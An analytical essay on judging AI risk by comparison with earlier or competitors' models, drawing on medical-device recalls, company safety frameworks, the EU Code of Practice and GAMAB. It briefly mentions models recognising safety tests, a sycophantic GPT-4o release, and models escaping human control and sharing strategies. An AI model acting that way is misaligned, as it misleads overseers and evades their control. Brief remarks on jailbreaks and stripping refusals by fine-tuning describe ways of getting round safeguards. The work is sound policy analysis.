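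In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had put in its most serious category. Of the devices involved, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Many of the most serious failures therefore involved devices that regulators had cleared by comparison with earlier ones. We can't infer that a 510(k) device is more likely to fail, because far more devices use that route.

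A later study gives better evidence about the comparisons themselves. Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, found that devices were about six times as likely to have a serious recall if their predicates had had one. Some of that difference may be because some types of device are riskier than others, but we would also expect it if new devices can inherit their predicates' faults.

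Chains of predicates can become very long. The DePuy ASR XL, a metal hip implant, reached American patients without a clinical trial, and its manufacturer recalled it in 2010. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's approval back through dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades.

In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably screen devices for safety, partly because nobody had systematically assessed the pre-1976 devices on which the system was built. The committee recommended replacing the route. The EU Code's exception for models released before July 2025 leaves a similar gap.

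The lesson about chains and untested starting points applies to AI, but the recall figures do not. AI models are harder to compare than hip implants. An implant has one purpose, so engineers can list most of the properties that matter, whereas a general-purpose model may differ from its predecessor in ways that nobody thought to compare. Unlike an implant, a model may also recognise a safety test, and more people try to make models fail.

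However, mistakes are sometimes much easier to correct with AI models than with medical implants. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own servers, while patients with faulty hip implants needed another operation. A developer that can withdraw a model quickly can rely more on comparison with earlier models for harms that are visible and reversible.

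## Comparing a model with those of competitors

Developers also compare their models with those of other companies, but usually to argue that criminals can already get the help they want from a competitor's model, so offering a similar one with weaker safeguards would add little risk. The competitor's model may serve as a reference here because it is dangerous, even though nobody has accepted its risk.

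### Absolute and marginal risk

Unlike absolute risk, which is the total, marginal risk depends on the choice of baseline. The policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research centre GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), describes marginal risk as generally easier to measure, because analysts have so little evidence about the absolute probability of a catastrophe.

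The choice of baseline can change the answer completely. In a hypothetical example, a developer expects 12 successful ransomware attacks a year in one region after it releases a new model.

| What criminals could use without the new model | Attacks per year without it | Attacks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 8 |
| The best models of 2023 | 5 | 7 |
| The developer's previous model | 9 | 3 |
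| A competitor's similar model with weaker safeguards | 11.5 | 0.5 |

If the developer accepts at most one additional attack a year, the new model is acceptable only if the baseline is the competitor's model. The absolute risk is 12 attacks a year whichever baseline the developer chooses. A regulator needs this total to decide whether the region can tolerate the risk. A company deciding whether to withhold one model has good reason to ask what withholding it would achieve, but it should not present the 0.5 additional attacks a year as the risk of using AI.

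A model's marginal risk can also change even if the model stays the same. If the competitor withdrew its model, the new model's contribution could rise from 0.5 attacks to as many as 3. A developer that relied on the comparison would then have to reconsider its decision.

With a baseline from a fixed date, a model is not judged less dangerous just because a competitor has released a similar one. Anthropic judges whether a model has reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by comparing what a team could do using the model with what it could do otherwise, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, accepts that fixed historical baselines are consistent and clear, but objects that they could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

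### What companies' frameworks allowed in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

The count covers very different policies. Amazon asked whether a model helps people more than publicly available research or existing tools, which might include other models. Microsoft made a similar comparison that explicitly included open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's "critical" threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that means two equally dangerous models could both fall below the threshold, because neither would be necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues could not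 tell how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained in any detail why they might lower their safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a section on marginal risk, and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a shorter passage. Williams and colleagues reproduce both clauses, which set these conditions:

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
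|---|---|---|
| What the other developer has done | Passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Developed or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards |
| Proof required | None stated | OpenAI must rigorously confirm it |
| Effect on total risk | Anthropic assumes its own contribution would be small | OpenAI must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase |
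| Limit on the reduction | None stated | OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's |
| Disclosure | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate | Announce the change and share information to support it |

OpenAI's clause is stricter in most respects. Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a competitor was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI has to confirm what has already happened. Neither clause requires the company to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves its own.

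### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's clause is not in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. For more advanced capabilities, it recommends stronger measures for the industry but does not promise to adopt them alone.

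Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead. If it judges that the absolute risk from the industry's AI systems is high, and relies partly on its own contribution being small, it must use its Risk Report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' and to explain how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits going ahead would bring, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These rules make Anthropic's reasoning more visible than the 2025 clause did, but they do not limit the absolute risk it may accept.

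The new policy also commits Anthropic to matching safer competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay its own work until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay its work.

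A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from unconditional to conditional commitments "massive". The earlier policy was already partly conditional, since Anthropic had included the clause about competitors in October 2024. But that clause described an exception, whereas dependence on other developers is part of the new policy's basic structure.

OpenAI's clause is probably still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on its legal duties that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. OpenAI does not appear to have published it, and in September *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework to OpenAI's newest model.

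### The case for lowering safeguards

Suppose the office assistant's filter stops 95% of requests for help with ransomware, but a competitor's equally capable model has almost no filter. Criminals who know this will use the competitor's model. The filter then protects few people, yet it still costs money and sometimes blocks security staff doing legitimate work. The company might do more good by spending the money to help small firms defend themselves.

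Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to release its model, so it needs good evidence in each case.

Williams and colleagues divide the argument into three claims a developer would have to establish: the competitor's model has passed the capability threshold, its safeguards are weaker than the developer's, and lowering the developer's safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

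### Whether the other model is as capable

Developers struggle to establish this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A company usually knows much less about a competitor's model. The competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated, or based on tests that are not comparable.

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on the most advanced AI, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

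Williams and colleagues worry mainly that a developer will overestimate the competitor's model, but underestimating its own model would be just as harmful. Testers can show that the competitor's model can write working ransomware by seeing it do so and checking that it had no help. To show that the developer's own model can do no more, they need an upper bound on its capabilities, which tests rarely provide. For instance, both models might succeed in 60% of attempts during testing, while better tools would raise the developer's model to 85% and leave the competitor's unchanged.

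Developers can reduce the uncertainty by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. But a company with weak safeguards may be the least willing to take part.

### Whether its safeguards are weaker

A company can try to bypass the filter on a competitor's chat assistant, but it cannot easily see how the competitor responds to misuse. Suppose testers find a jailbreak in an afternoon. The competitor might detect most criminals who use that jailbreak and close their accounts within an hour. The testers could then conclude that the filter is weak, but not that the competitor's protection is weak overall.

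Williams and colleagues point out that companies often keep their safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and that different techniques can protect equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of judging their own safeguards, so they probably could not judge a competitor's reliably. They may also be biased, overrating their own measures and underrating everyone else's.

OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which is the right standard, but the company could rarely meet it for a closed model. InfoCom reports that OpenAI says it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic likewise says that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, and that it will then have to use its best judgement.

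### Whether total risk would stay the same

Even with perfect information about both models, a developer would need to know how criminals choose between them. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and one of them weakens its filter. The other four then lower theirs but keep them slightly stronger than the weakest one, as OpenAI's clause would require. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeed in getting help:

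| Invented figures | Criminals spread evenly across the five models | All criminals use the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| All five filters stop 95% | 5% | 5% |
| One filter stops only 40% | 16% | 60% |
| The other four filters drop to 45% | 56% | 60% |

The other companies' decision makes no difference if every criminal finds the weakest model, but it multiplies the number of successful requests by 3.5 if criminals use whichever model they already know. Williams and colleagues think criminals might well be unaware of the riskiest model, and might prefer a better-known one. They expect switching models to be easy in most cases, but not all.

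Criminals can also use several models together. Suppose an attack has two independent stages. One model completes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and another model has the opposite strengths. Each would complete the whole attack 9% of the time, so they look equally dangerous. A criminal who used the better model for each stage would succeed 81% of the time. If one model were already available without safeguards, removing the other's safeguards would make attacks nine times as likely to succeed. Williams and colleagues cite research by Jones and colleagues (2024) on such combinations, and think a second risky model would probably give criminals more help.

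The argument fails more clearly for accidents. If a competitor's model gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000, a company that weakens its safeguards to the same level exposes its own users to the same danger. Those users weren't looking for a harmful model, so the availability of another one doesn't reduce their risk.

Each additional model creates another chance of losing control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would make the combined danger greater than the sum of the separate dangers.

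OpenAI could reply that its clause already excludes these cases, because it forbids any reduction that would meaningfully increase overall risk. If applied strictly, the clause would cover little more than deliberate misuse by people who know about the other model and can easily switch to it. However, OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic assumed in its 2025 clause that the increase would be small.

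### Open-weight models

The argument from comparable models is hardest to criticize when those models have public weights. Anyone can download such a model and test it thoroughly. Skilled users can also fine-tune it to remove its trained refusals and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, so a company doesn't have to guess how well the safeguards would hold against a determined criminal. The developer cannot recall the weights, so the baseline risk will not fall later.

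That settles much of the uncertainty about capability and safeguards, but not about total risk. A criminal may struggle to run a large open model and find a closed chat service much easier to use. The closed model may also have strengths that the open one lacks. The availability of an open model without safeguards also does not reduce the accidents that a closed model causes among its own users.

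OpenAI made comparisons of this kind before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as an attacker could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges with coding tools. They then compared the fine-tuned versions with closed and open models.

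Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had judged below its "High" threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss increased the biological capability available to the public slightly at most. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 mattered more because it linked gpt-oss to a threshold that did not depend on what competitors had released. If OpenAI had relied only on the comparison with other open models, it could have justified releasing a dangerous model once another company had released one. Both comparisons depended on OpenAI's researchers being as good at fine-tuning as later attackers, who will have more time and better tools.

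Developers who plan to publish weights should also try to remove the safeguards from both models before comparing them, since attackers can remove them too.

Safeguards on a closed model are worth keeping while open models are less capable, even if criminals will eventually get the same capability from an open model. Suppose open models reach a given level of hacking skill six months after closed ones. A good filter on the closed model would give software companies up to six months to repair flaws before criminals could find them with an open model. When an open model catches up, the filter will prevent fewer attacks, but the repairs will still protect people.

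### The EU's exemption from security duties

The EU Code of Practice normally requires developers to protect their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It exempts a model from these duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model when a better one is free.

The Code's exemption requires the model to be inferior, which makes it narrower than the rule Google DeepMind set itself in September 2025. Under that rule, the company may adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security, so an equally capable model could qualify.

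The Code does not specify how to compare the two models' capabilities. A thief might want a model for one dangerous skill even if its overall score is lower than an open model's, so it would be safer to apply the exemption only if an open model is at least as good in every field that matters to a serious risk.

The reasoning also applies better to theft than to tampering. If someone broke into the office assistant's servers and altered the model to leak customers' email, those customers would be harmed even if a better model existed elsewhere. A developer that qualifies for the exemption still has a good reason to control who can change its model.

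Developers must still implement safety measures such as filters when the exemption applies. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether developers may use competitors' models as a baseline when judging those measures. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the brief, was also a vice-chair for the Code, so the uncertainty is unlikely to come from a careless reading of it.

The wording gives some support to a strict answer. Developers must find that the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and another company's dangerous release does not obviously make them so. The rule on safe reference models also supports a strict answer, since a competitor's model can serve as a reference only if its own risk is acceptable. However, developers may consider the capabilities of other models on the market when they analyse a risk, so they could argue that the other models a criminal could use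 affect how much risk stems from their own.

### How standards can erode

Standards could fall suddenly if several companies have clauses like OpenAI's. If one released a capable model with weak safeguards, the others might lower theirs to avoid losing customers, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can fall, but that limit drops whenever the competitor's safeguards weaken, as it did for the four companies in the example.

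A gradual decline would be harder to notice. Suppose six companies each release two models a year, and each company treats a 5% increase in total risk as immaterial. If every release adds 5%, total risk will grow by about 80% in a year. A developer that keeps a fixed reference can detect small increases accumulating across its own versions but will miss those its competitors add. Someone has to estimate the total for the whole industry, and Williams and colleagues suggest that a regulator or another outside body could monitor it.

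The problem of responsibility resembles the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, so each company's marginal effect is zero, although together they caused the disease. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable anyway. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor could be in a particularly weak position, because it could hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

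*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that comparisons with competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards. It finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. Vague commitments make this weakening harder to prove, because a company can lower its safeguards without clearly breaking a promise.

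Competition does not always have this effect. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and acknowledged a competitive cost, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI later called for common standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. The pause shows that a company can act more cautiously than its competitors for a time, but the call for common standards suggests OpenAI doesn't expect voluntary caution to be enough.

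### At least as safe as existing systems

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A company that wants to run a new type of train therefore cannot justify a worse braking system by pointing to a competitor with more accidents.

GAMAB is closer to the EU Code's rule for similarly safe models than to the companies' clauses, because GAMAB and the Code's rule both use an accepted level of safety as a minimum. Under the clauses, a company could instead treat another developer's failure as a reason to do less. GAMAB also tends to raise the standard over time if new systems keep improving on old ones, because each improvement becomes part of the state of the art.

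The GAMAB principle would be harder to apply to AI than to trains. A new train often replaces an old one, so keeping the risk per journey constant may also keep the total risk roughly constant. A new AI model is usually added to those already in use, and may attract millions of new users. Ten equally safe models with the same number of users each could cause ten times as many accidents as one. Regulators using GAMAB for AI would therefore need to limit total risk as well as compare each new model with the best existing ones.
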